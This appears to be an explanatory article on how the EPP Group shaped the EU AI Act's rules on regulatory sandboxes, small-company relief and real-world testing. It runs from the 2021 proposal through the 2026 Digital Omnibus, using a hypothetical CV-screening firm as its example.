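# The EPP Group and the AI Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes and small companies

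## The EPP Group's part in making the AI Act

The European People's Party (EPP) Group is the centre-right political group in the European Parliament and the largest group there, with 185 of 720 seats. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Since 2021, EPP members have pressed for measures to make those requirements easier for companies to meet: supervised test programmes (AI regulatory sandboxes), trials of unfinished systems in real-world conditions, and lighter paperwork for small firms. They did so in the negotiations that produced the Act in 2024, and again when the EU amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

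The European Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common text. Hardly any clause has a single author, and a request from an EPP member may appear in the final law because the group persuaded the others, because the Commission had already proposed it, or because the Council or another group wanted the same thing.

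### Duties, company sizes and an example

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that has its own EU safety laws, such as a medical device or toy (Annex I of the Act), or because it has a sensitive use, such as recruitment or law enforcement (Annex III).

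Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider has to set up a process for finding and reducing risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping across the firm. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses the provider does this itself, but some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside body to do it. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system's performance.

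A company with eight employees and 1.5 million euros in annual turnover might sell employers a CV-screening tool that ranks job candidates. This is a high-risk use. The Commission reasoned in 2021 that recruitment systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can repeat old patterns of discrimination. Eva Maydell, the EPP member who wrote the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), proposed removing task allocation from the passage giving these reasons but left recruitment in it. She objected to the cost of meeting the duties but did not dispute that they should apply to such a tool.

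How much help the company can get depends on its size. The Act uses the following categories:

| Category | Staff | Financial limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | fewer than 10 | turnover or balance sheet up to €2 million |
| Small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), which includes microenterprises | fewer than 250 | turnover up to €50 million or balance sheet up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750, and too large to be an SME | turnover up to €150 million or balance sheet up to €129 million |

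The CV-screening company is a microenterprise as long as no larger firm owns it, because the staff and turnover of linked companies count towards the limits. The signed text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added the small mid-cap category to the Act by reference to a Commission recommendation of May 2025.

### Who negotiated for the group

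Each committee in charge of a draft law appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads the work. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Other committees may send opinions, which are lists of amendments that the lead committees consider but usually do not have to adopt.

The two lead rapporteurs on the original AI Act came from other groups, Brando Benifei from the Socialists and Democrats and Dragoş Tudorache from the liberal Renew Europe group. They acted for the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees. The joint committee report from the European Parliament (2023) lists two EPP members as rapporteurs for opinions, Maydell of Bulgaria for the Industry Committee and Axel Voss of Germany for the Legal Affairs Committee. Voss also wrote the 2022 report of the Parliament's special committee on AI and was a shadow rapporteur on the Act.

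The role of Deirdre Clune, an Irish member, is less clear, because EPP material describes it in two ways. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, a sponsored article in the *Irish Examiner*, calls her the EPP Group's lead negotiator on the Act. In the EPP Group's *World's first rules governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the group's Irish delegation called her the "lead lawmaker" for the drafting of the Act. That overstates her role, since Benifei and Tudorache led. The title of lead negotiator is compatible with Voss's, because two committees shared the file and the group could have more than one negotiator.

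The group's position was stronger on the Omnibus because it held one of the two lead posts, having held neither between 2021 and 2024. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported in January that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, had become co-rapporteur for the Internal Market Committee, alongside Michael McNamara of Renew Europe for the Civil Liberties Committee. Voss was the EPP's shadow rapporteur in McNamara's committee.

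### From the proposal to the Act, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 already contained an article on regulatory sandboxes and another on help for small providers, so neither idea began with the EPP Group's amendments. In her draft opinion of 3 March 2022, Maydell welcomed the article on small providers and asked for stronger sandbox provisions with "a more European dimension".

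Voss's special committee adopted his report the same month by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee*. The report was not binding. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), it recommended that digital laws avoid unnecessary administrative burdens for SMEs and start-ups. In the EPP Group's *Conclusions of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, Maydell and Voss later wrote that the group had pushed for an ambitious approach to sandboxes and support for smaller companies, and that the resulting roadmap "strongly shaped the Parliament's stances on AI". The roadmap may well have moved opinion in the Parliament, but it came eleven months after the Commission's proposal, so it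 cannot explain the measures already in that proposal.

The Industry Committee adopted Maydell's opinion on 14 June 2022 by 61 votes to 2, after members of several groups had amended it. Her March draft is therefore better evidence of what an EPP member asked for than the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). Her draft, for instance, recommended AI as a means of reaching carbon neutrality, and the committee added that AI systems themselves should use less energy and fewer resources. The Legal Affairs Committee approved Voss's opinion on 5 September by 17 votes to 1, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022) recorded. Its main features were exceptions for research and for dealings between businesses, and a clearer division of responsibilities.

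The two lead committees voted on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Roll call vote results* (2023) show 83 members in favour, including Clune and Maydell. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and talks with the Council ran until December. On 13 March 2024 the Parliament approved the negotiated text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. A week before that vote, Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024) reported that many in the EPP Group disliked the compromise and that Voss was already suggesting fixes. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were due to begin later.

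### The Digital Omnibus, 2025 to 2026

The EPP Group (2025) adopted its *Position Paper on Digital Policy* on 7 October 2025. The group called for an omnibus law to cut red tape and remove overlaps between digital rules, and for SME reliefs to be extended to small mid-caps. On 19 November, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which included both kinds of change for the AI Act. This sequence is only weak evidence of the group's influence, because the Commission had already defined the small mid-cap in May.

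The proposal also delayed the high-risk duties. In the Commission's version, their start date depended on when technical standards became available, with final cut-off dates in case the standards came late. Parliament and Council turned the cut-offs into fixed start dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for Annex I products.

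The official reason was that companies lacked the tools to comply. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, so its provider does not have to interpret the law itself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the bodies were still working on the rest. Maydell and Voss wrote in the special committee conclusions that the EPP Group had insisted on having standards ready before the Act took effect.

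The Parliament's committees backed the Omnibus on 18 March 2026, and the plenary adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), Kokalari named a longer preparation period for companies and less bureaucracy as the group's top priority. The group had stressed the same points before the March committee vote in *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026). Neither text mentions sandboxes, which Maydell had called one of her biggest concerns in 2022.

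Support had fallen by the final vote on 16 June 2026, which was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. In *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, Pisonero Hernández describes pressure from both sides. The conservative ECR group had said it would abstain because the text simplified too little, and Renew Europe shared that complaint. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act. The EPP therefore ended up with a middle position, which fits its own account of a compromise but makes it harder to credit the group with any single clause.

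The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

The delay gives the CV-screening company sixteen more months, and possibly much longer. The European Parliament and Council kept a rule that exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly. If the company sells its tool before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it can keep selling it without meeting the new duties. Tools intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. A company that keeps improving its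 software, as most do, will probably lose the exemption sooner.

### Old and new article numbers

EPP amendments from 2022 use the numbering of the Commission's proposal, which differs from that of the final Act.

| 2021 proposal | Subject | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Setting up and running regulatory sandboxes | Articles 57 and 58 |
| Article 54 | Reuse of personal data in a sandbox for public-interest projects | Article 59 |
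| none | Testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, and the consent of test subjects | Articles 60 and 61 |
| Article 55 | Support for small providers and users | Article 62 |
| none | Simplified quality management for microenterprises | Article 63 |

Intermediate drafts mark added articles with letters, such as 53a or 54a. The Omnibus added Article 60a, on real-world testing of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft.

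### The group's argument

The EPP's case for sandboxes and lighter duties, which is spread across its papers, starts from the premise that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A provider needs legal advice, documentation and a quality management system whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Maydell pointed to one such cost in her draft, warning that even medium-sized firms "may sometimes lack the legal resources and training" to understand and follow the rules.

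If that is right, compliance takes up a larger share of turnover at small firms. A company with turnover T spends F/T + v of it on compliance, where F is the fixed cost and v is the part of the cost that grows with sales, as a share of turnover. The first term shrinks as the company grows. With an illustrative F of 100,000 euros, the CV-screening company would spend 6.7 per cent of its turnover on fixed costs, and a company with a turnover of 50 million euros would spend 0.2 per cent.

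The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on an assumption that is only partly true. A large provider with twenty high-risk systems has to document all twenty, and the work needed to check training data depends more on the system than on the size of the firm. High relative costs are a good reason to give small firms cheaper ways to meet the standard, but a much weaker reason to lower it, because a job applicant whom a biased tool wrongly rejects loses the job whatever the size of the vendor.

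The cost argument is much weaker for small mid-caps, since a company with 100 million euros in turnover would spend only 0.1 per cent of it on the same fixed cost. The main argument for including them is that firms have a reason to stay small if they lose their reliefs on outgrowing the SME definition. The European Parliament and Council made this argument in the Omnibus. Extending the reliefs raises the size at which companies lose them, but those that outgrow the small mid-cap definition will still lose them.

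Delay alone postpones the cost of compliance without reducing it. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly bought time. The criticism is fair for the new dates, unless the standards arrive in the meantime and make compliance cheaper.

In its 2025 position paper, the EPP Group applied the cost argument well beyond AI. It asked for more regulatory sandboxes and a "One-in-Two-out" rule, under which every euro of cost from a new law would require two euros of savings elsewhere in the same policy area. It also wanted the Commission to at least double the staff and funding of the units that implement digital law, so it was asking for both cheaper compliance and stronger enforcement.

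Maydell's justification for the Industry Committee opinion presents sandboxes as a way to reduce the cost of compliance through "compliance-by-design". A company that works with a regulator while building a system can correct mistakes before they become expensive, and spends less on guessing what the law requires. This is plausible for the CV-screening company, which has no legal department and would otherwise pay outside lawyers for an opinion that no authority has to accept. But the justification doesn't estimate the savings, and supervision also takes staff time. The company saves money only if the regulator's guidance costs less than the lawyers' and still counts once the tool is on sale.

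## Regulatory sandboxes: who runs them, who gets in and what participants gain

The AI Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a "controlled framework" in which a company can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system. A competent authority, a public body in charge of applying the Act, must set it up. The definition, quoted in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), also requires a sandbox plan, a time limit and regulatory supervision.

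The CV-screening company could test its tool in a laboratory without joining a sandbox, by running the ranking model on old applications and judging the errors itself. In a sandbox it could run the same test, but the authority would agree to the method beforehand and comment on the results. The company would still have to meet the Act's requirements before selling the tool, although the sandbox limits the authority's power to impose fines. The company would not receive a certificate, because only a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose, can certify a high-risk system.

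### From application to exit report

A company would first apply to the authority that runs the sandbox. The European Union's *Article 58 Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the Commission to adopt common rules that open sandboxes to any provider meeting the selection criteria. Under those rules, the authority must answer applicants within three months and give SMEs free access, apart from exceptional costs.

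If the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. For the CV-screening tool, the plan might include testing whether the model ranks women below equally qualified men. The authority then advises the company on the Act's requirements, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the company's remedies work. Because CVs contain personal data, the data protection authority also takes part. The sandbox authority can suspend the testing if the company cannot reduce a serious risk.

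At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, their results and the lessons learned. On request, it also gives the company written proof of the activities completed successfully. Article 57 of the adopted Act requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities (the national inspectors of products on sale) to take these documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

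This faster assessment does little for the CV-screening company, which carries out its own conformity assessment and doesn't have to wait for a notified body. The company can use the exit report as evidence in its own file and later show it to an inspector, who must consider it but can still find that the tool breaks the rules. A medical device maker that needs an outside assessment may gain more, although the Act does not specify how much time the report should save.

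The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states, can read an exit report only if the company agrees. Publishing it requires the consent of both the company and the authority. This protects trade secrets, but other small companies may never see advice that would have helped them.

### Maydell's European programme

The Commission's 2021 proposal allowed national authorities to set up sandboxes but did not require them to. Maydell's draft of March 2022 for the European Parliament's Industry Committee would have given the Commission the leading role in establishing the sandboxes and supervising participants together with national authorities. Maydell argued that a programme "centrally run by the Commission" would keep the single market from fragmenting and stop companies from seeking out the most lenient authority.

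Her amendments proposed a less centralised system than this explanation implied. They described the Commission's role as "complementary". Experienced member states would build on their own expertise, and others could ask for technical help and resources. The draft did not specify who would decide if the Commission and a national authority disagreed about a participant.

A new Annex IXa detailed the programme. Participants would get "pre-deployment services", such as preliminary registration of their system, help with compliance research and access to EU testing facilities. They would also get standardisation documents, an online social platform and lists of investors, which have little to do with supervision. Digital innovation hubs, which advise companies, would put entrepreneurs in touch with authorities for non-binding guidance.

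Later, the programme would run two types of sandbox: physical ones for AI built into products or services, and "cyber" ones for stand-alone software such as the CV-screening tool. The Commission would launch each phase only after the previous one had succeeded. The programme would include an evaluation of whether it was achieving its objectives at a reasonable cost. The evaluation was probably the most useful part of the annex, since the case for sandboxes depends on savings that nobody had measured.

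In June 2022 the European Parliament's Industry Committee adopted an opinion that returned the task of setting up sandboxes to national authorities, "in collaboration with the Commission". The opinion turned Maydell's programme into a "work programme", which would help member states develop physical and cyber sandboxes instead of running them itself. It also moved coordination to the AI Board. But the committee kept the Commission's part in supervising participants, which was odd given that national authorities were to establish the sandboxes.

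Members also added requirements that admission be transparent and competitive, that participants could get help assessing effects on fundamental rights and the environment, and that the Commission's annual reports cover energy use. Only 20 of the 61 members who voted for the opinion belonged to the EPP Group. Another 13 were Socialists and Democrats, 10 came from Renew Europe and 9 from the Greens, while both votes against came from The Left. The vote covered the whole opinion, so it does not measure support for sandboxes alone, but no large group objected to the programme enough to vote against the opinion.

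Parts of Annex IXa survived almost word for word. Maydell's draft called for tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining dimensions of AI systems", and the same phrase appears in Parliament's 2023 mandate and in Article 58 of the Act. Article 58 also directs participants to pre-deployment services. Her draft came more than a year before the mandate, so it is the likely source of this wording. But these features are secondary, and the Act leaves out the Commission-led programme, the two types of sandbox and the phased launch.

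### Voss's amendments

Voss wanted to turn the Commission's option into a duty. *Activities of Axel Voss related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on Parltrack, a site that republishes parliamentary records, lists the June 2022 amendments that carry his name but not who else signed them.

Amendment 2288 would have required each member state to set up several physical and digital sandboxes six months before the Act applied. Under amendment 2312, access would have been free for companies of any size, apart from exceptional costs. Participation could have lasted up to two years, with a possible one-year extension. Under amendment 2339, member states were to admit as many providers as possible and could have used virtual sandboxes to help meet demand.

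Under amendment 2303, the sandboxes' aims included faster market access, greater legal certainty and a better understanding of AI among regulators. Amendment 2337 left the detailed rules on admission and exit to the Commission, which was to work closely with stakeholders. In amendment 2342, Voss also adopted the Industry Committee's EU work programme, so his design complemented Maydell's. He had been less ambitious in the Legal Affairs Committee. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) left the sandbox articles unchanged and called for the AI Board to help keep national sandboxes consistent.

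The final Act is narrower than these amendments. It requires one sandbox per member state and guarantees free access only to SMEs. This limit is sensible because free places for large companies would use up public staff time, and those companies can afford to buy similar help elsewhere. The Act also drops the two-year maximum and ties how long a project can stay to its complexity and scale.

Voss's text used the same wording about complexity and scale, but this is poor evidence of his influence. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 also used that wording and contained a similar list of aims. Voss may have borrowed from Council drafts, which circulated throughout that year.

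### The presumption of conformity that Parliament lost

The texts differed most on who had to run a sandbox and on what a company could take away from it.

| Text | National sandboxes | EU-level sandboxes | Legal effect on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Optional | Only the European Data Protection Supervisor could set one up | None specified |
| Maydell's draft, March 2022 | Commission and member states set them up together | Commission-led programme | None specified |
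| Industry Committee opinion, June 2022 | Member states set them up with the Commission | Work programme to support member states | None specified |
| Voss's amendments, June 2022 | Several per country, six months before the Act applies | Same work programme | None specified |
| Council position, December 2022 | Optional | No general EU-level sandbox | Authorities could consider written proof and an exit report |
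| Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | At least one per country, or a joint one | Commission could set them up | Presumption of conformity |
| AI Act, 2024 | At least one per country, or a joint one, by 2 August 2026 | Only for EU institutions | Authorities must take written proof and an exit report positively into account |
| Omnibus, 2026 | Same duty, by 2 August 2027 | AI Office may set one up | Unchanged |

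Parliament's mandate of June 2023 allowed high-risk systems to leave a sandbox with a presumption of conformity for the specific requirements that the authority had assessed there (European Parliament, 2024). This means that authorities must treat a system as compliant with those requirements unless they can show that it is not. Neither Maydell's draft nor Voss's amendments had asked for such a presumption.

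The drafting was partly circular, because a second sentence granted the presumption "insofar as the AI system complies with the requirements when exiting the sandbox". Read literally, that sentence would have required a company to prove compliance to benefit from a presumption meant to spare it that proof.

The idea still had merit. A company that has opened its system to a regulator and followed the regulator's advice should not have to argue the same points again with another official. Without some assurance of this, a small company may prefer to spend its time on an ordinary conformity assessment.

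The main argument against the presumption is that a sandbox authority sees only one version of a system for a limited time. If the CV-screening company later retrains its model, the earlier findings may no longer hold. It would also have let the most lenient authority in the EU clear systems for sale in every member state, which would have encouraged the shopping around that Maydell wanted to prevent.

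The negotiators settled on the exit report and written proof, which are closer to the Council's solution than to Parliament's. The word "positively" makes them somewhat stronger than in the Council's version, which only allowed authorities to take the documents into account. But the company must still show that it complies.

### Competing sandboxes and the Omnibus

A week before Parliament approved the Act, *Ten steps to make the AI Act an EU success story* (Voss, 2024) warned against "multiple but very similar national Regulatory Sandboxes that are competing with each other". In the fifth step, Voss asked the Commission to start drafting the common rules immediately and to encourage sandboxes for particular industries.

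This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 amendment, since even two sandboxes per country would have meant 54 across the EU. The two positions are compatible only if each sandbox specialises. Specialisation has an advantage, because an authority that has already examined ten recruitment tools will give better advice on the eleventh, while a general national sandbox with a few places might admit only one. But employment law and the language of CVs differ between countries, so a single European sandbox for recruitment would still need national expertise.

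The Commission took well over a year to publish a draft of the implementing act that sets out the common rules. The law firm CMS reported that the public could comment until 30 December 2025. On 16 February 2026, the Commission consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions. The rules were still a draft when the EDPS (2026) gave its formal comments on 6 March.

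In that draft, the European Commission came close to Voss's request by describing sector-specific sandboxes as useful, but it did not oblige anyone to create them. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the text, also call for transparent admission criteria and wide sharing of results. Wide sharing will be hard if companies keep their exit reports confidential.

The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the deadline for member states to have a working national sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. A member state without one in December 2026 is therefore not breaking the Act. Governments can also meet the duty by setting up a joint sandbox or joining an existing one that gives their companies equivalent coverage.

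The new timetable is better for companies in one respect, because it leaves four months between the deadline for setting up the sandboxes and the start of the duties for Annex III systems. Originally, both fell on the same day, too late for the sandboxes to help anyone prepare. The Omnibus delayed the duties for longer than the sandboxes, but the gap is still very short, and Voss had requested six months. If the CV-screening company applied on 2 August 2027 and the authority took the full three months to reply, the company would have one month left before the duties began.

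The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises certain AI models and systems, to set up a sandbox at EU level. Parliament had asked for EU-level sandboxes in 2023 but failed to get them into the Act. The Commission revived the idea in its November 2025 proposal, under which the sandbox would have operated from 2028. The adopted text gives no date and says only that the AI Office "may" set one up.

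The new sandbox is much smaller than Maydell's programme. It covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. Broadly, these are systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Small companies get priority access, but few of them develop such models or run such platforms. The CV-screening company would probably buy a model from a larger developer, so it would have to use a national sandbox. The new sandbox adds a European level but does little about the national duplication that worried both Maydell and Voss.

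### Do sandboxes help small companies?

Citing reports by the OECD and the World Bank, the European Parliamentary Research Service says the main benefits of sandboxes are better policy, help for companies developing compliant products, and safer products for consumers. These benefits are plausible, but showing that sandboxes reduce costs for small companies would require comparing participants with similar companies that did not take part.

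The best evidence of this kind comes from finance. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues studied the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs for financial technology companies. Companies that entered raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards, relative to those that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50 per cent. The economists attributed this partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty and partly to investors knowing more about the companies.

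The result gives the EPP's argument some support, but it does not transfer easily to the AI Act. Many financial companies need a licence before they can serve customers, and the British sandbox can help them get one. The CV-screening company needs no licence, and its exit report is a weaker signal to investors. The study also measured funding, not the cost of compliance. Because the regulator chooses who gets in, some of the difference in funding may reflect the regulator's skill in picking promising companies.

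Spain has the most relevant experience with AI sandboxes. It created a pilot by royal decree in November 2023, before the Act was final, and admitted twelve high-risk systems in 2025. The pilot has helped the Spanish authorities write practical guides to the Act's requirements, which companies outside the sandbox can also use. But it cannot show how much money participation saves, because it has only twelve selected volunteers and no comparison group.

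Capacity could be limited. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox the size of Spain's, there would be room for 324 systems at a time. Each place needs officials who understand machine learning, product law and data protection, and the authorities need the same people for enforcement. The Act requires member states to provide sufficient resources but sets no minimum number of places or staff. Most small providers will probably never take part, so published guidance may help more of them than the sandbox.

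The second difficulty is coordination. Two authorities could give different advice on the same question, such as how much bias testing a recruitment tool needs, which would give companies a reason to apply to the less demanding one. Article 58 partly addresses this by requiring common procedures and equal legal effect for participation across the EU. But equal legal effect also makes consistent advice more important, because a careless exit report from one country has the same effect in all the others.

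Even a well-staffed and consistent sandbox has to attract applicants, since participation is voluntary. If one of the CV-screening company's eight employees spent half their time on the sandbox for a year, the company would give up about 6 per cent of its working hours. It would also have to show its weaknesses to a public authority. In return it would get free advice and a document that later inspectors must consider but need not follow. That could be worthwhile for a company with an unusual system and no lawyers, but one with a conventional product might do better to wait for the harmonised standards, which do carry a presumption of conformity.

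## Which rules are relaxed while a system is being tested

Most of the AI Act's duties begin only when a system goes on the market or into service. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, so the CV-screening company can run its model on its own computers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as ranking applicants for an actual job. The Act has separate rules for those tests. A company in a sandbox also gets some protection from fines and, for certain projects, wider access to personal data.

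Voss tabled amendments on fines, liability, personal data and real-world testing in June 2022. Parltrack's copies of the amendments run deleted and inserted words together, so they show the direction of a proposal more reliably than its exact legal effect. The amendments are also one EPP member's proposals and may not reflect the group's position.

### Fines

Amendment 2315 appears to have aimed for broad immunity. It would have barred administrative enforcement under any applicable EU or national law against participants who acted in good faith. On a wide reading, that would have covered fines and orders to stop or correct a practice.

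The final rule is narrower. Under Article 57(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers another law only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervision and gave guidance on compliance. In the CV-screening trial, a data protection authority that helped to supervise could not fine the company for following its advice, but a labour inspectorate that was not involved could, if national law gave it that power.

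Oddly, the sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers", while the sentence on liability mentions providers as well. A company testing its first product is clearly a prospective provider, but one testing a new version of a tool it already sells might have to argue that it is one too.

The practical argument for Voss's broader version is that a company will be reluctant to show a regulator its system's faults if another regulator can fine it for them. The objection is that the immunity would have restricted authorities that had never examined the system. Sandboxes are common in financial technology, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the AI Act covers a much wider range of risks. A financial regulator can mostly relax rules that it enforces itself, whereas a recruitment tool also falls under employment, equality and data protection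 law. The final rule sensibly links immunity to the authorities' involvement, although it leaves the company to make sure that the right ones are involved.

The protection from fines probably matters less than it seems, since few regulators would fine a company for following their own advice. The authority can also still suspend the test.

### Liability to third parties

The Act does not relax liability for damage. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) notes that sandbox participants remain liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. Article 60 has an equivalent rule for tests outside a sandbox. The Commission's 2021 proposal already kept participants liable, so if Voss's amendment 2320 was meant to soften that rule, it failed.

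If the CV-screening tool wrongly filters out a qualified applicant during a supervised trial, the applicant can still claim compensation under national law. In a discrimination case, the claim is usually against the employer, who may try to recover the money from the company. The authority's approval of the trial does not bind the court.

A firm with 1.5 million euros in turnover could lose a large part of its annual income in one dispute, even if it did everything the authority asked. But waiving the firm's liability would move the loss to the applicant, who gains nothing from the experiment and has even less control over it. Insurance or a public guarantee would be better, because either would protect the company without leaving the applicant to pay.

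### Personal data

A company that wants to train a recruitment model needs CVs. Employers hold many from past vacancies, but the applicants supplied them to get a particular job. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, data can be reused for a new purpose only with consent, under a specific law, or if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned.

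Amendment 2367 would have treated the reuse of personal data in a sandbox as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The GDPR already presumes compatibility for scientific research and statistics, subject to safeguards. For the CV-screening company, the amendment would have removed one of the main legal obstacles to using old applications.

Article 59 of the Act permits the reuse of personal data in a sandbox only for projects that serve a substantial public interest in a listed area. The areas in the final text, published by the Council of the EU, include health care, environmental protection, energy sustainability, the safety of transport and critical infrastructure, and the quality of public services. Recruitment is not on the list. A tool for hiring civil servants might qualify as improving public administration, but a product for private employers would not.

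Even a qualifying project has to meet strict conditions:

- The provider must need the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The data must stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter, and the provider may not share any personal data created in the sandbox outside it.
- The processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people in the data.
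- The provider must monitor for high risks to those people, be able to stop the processing, and delete the data when the project or the retention period ends.
- The authority must publish a short summary of the project, except for sensitive operational data from law enforcement, border control, immigration or asylum authorities.

The ban on decisions would stop a company from using Article 59 to rank live candidates even if recruitment were on the list. Police projects need a specific EU or national law as well as these safeguards.

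The case against Voss's approach is that a commercial sandbox is not much like scientific research. A researcher normally publishes findings about a group, while the CV-screening company would use people's applications to build a product to sell to employers. People who applied for a job five years ago could hardly have expected that. The strongest reply is that the alternative may be worse for future applicants, since a company with too little data may miss a bias that a larger sample would reveal.

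The Omnibus partly answers that reply. Its new Article 4a, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health data, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act already had a similar rule for these providers, and the Omnibus extended it to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to other kinds of AI. The provider must keep the sensitive data from other parties, delete it afterwards and show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Article 4a does not require a sandbox. It is more useful to the CV-screening company than Article 59, although it does not give a general right to train on old CVs.

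In amendment 312, Voss also proposed that the Act's opening citations mention a joint opinion by the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The citation would not have given either body any power over a project. The duty to involve data protection authorities in a sandbox has more practical effect, and the Omnibus requires the Commission's common rules to cover their role.

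### Real-world tests inside and outside a sandbox

The AI Act defines real-world testing so that a test that meets its conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. This is the main relaxation for such testing, because the test does not trigger the full set of high-risk duties. A company that ignores the conditions loses this protection and may have put a non-compliant system into service.

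Amendment 2302 concerned tests inside a sandbox. Article 57 permits these tests under the authority's supervision. The Council's position of December 2022 also provided for them, so the final rule is weak evidence of Voss's influence. The Omnibus has since merged some of the paperwork by requiring the sandbox plan to include the real-world testing plan.

The separate regime for tests outside a sandbox most likely came from the Council. Its December 2022 position had two articles on such tests, 54a and 54b, while Parliament's 2023 mandate had no equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, the regime is meant to speed up the development and market entry of high-risk systems, with guarantees for people the tests may affect.

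Under Article 60, the provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. The provider must also register the test in an EU database. Police, migration and border-control tests go into a non-public section, and tests on critical infrastructure follow a separate registration rule.

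A test may last up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The authority can carry out unannounced inspections. The provider must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the risk. If it can't, it must suspend or end the test.

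Article 61 also requires informed consent. Before the test, participants must be told its purpose, conditions and expected duration, how to ask for a result to be reversed, and that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. They receive a dated copy of their consent. If they withdraw, they can ask for their personal data to be permanently deleted, but withdrawing does not undo work the provider has already done.

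The police can test a system without the subjects' consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome harms the subjects and that the police delete the data afterwards. This exception is the regime's weakest point for fundamental rights. Someone whose face is scanned by an experimental recognition system may never learn of the test, and cannot look it up because the register entry is secret. The ban on negative effects offers formal protection, but people cannot complain about a test they do not know about, so enforcement depends on how closely the authority supervises testing.

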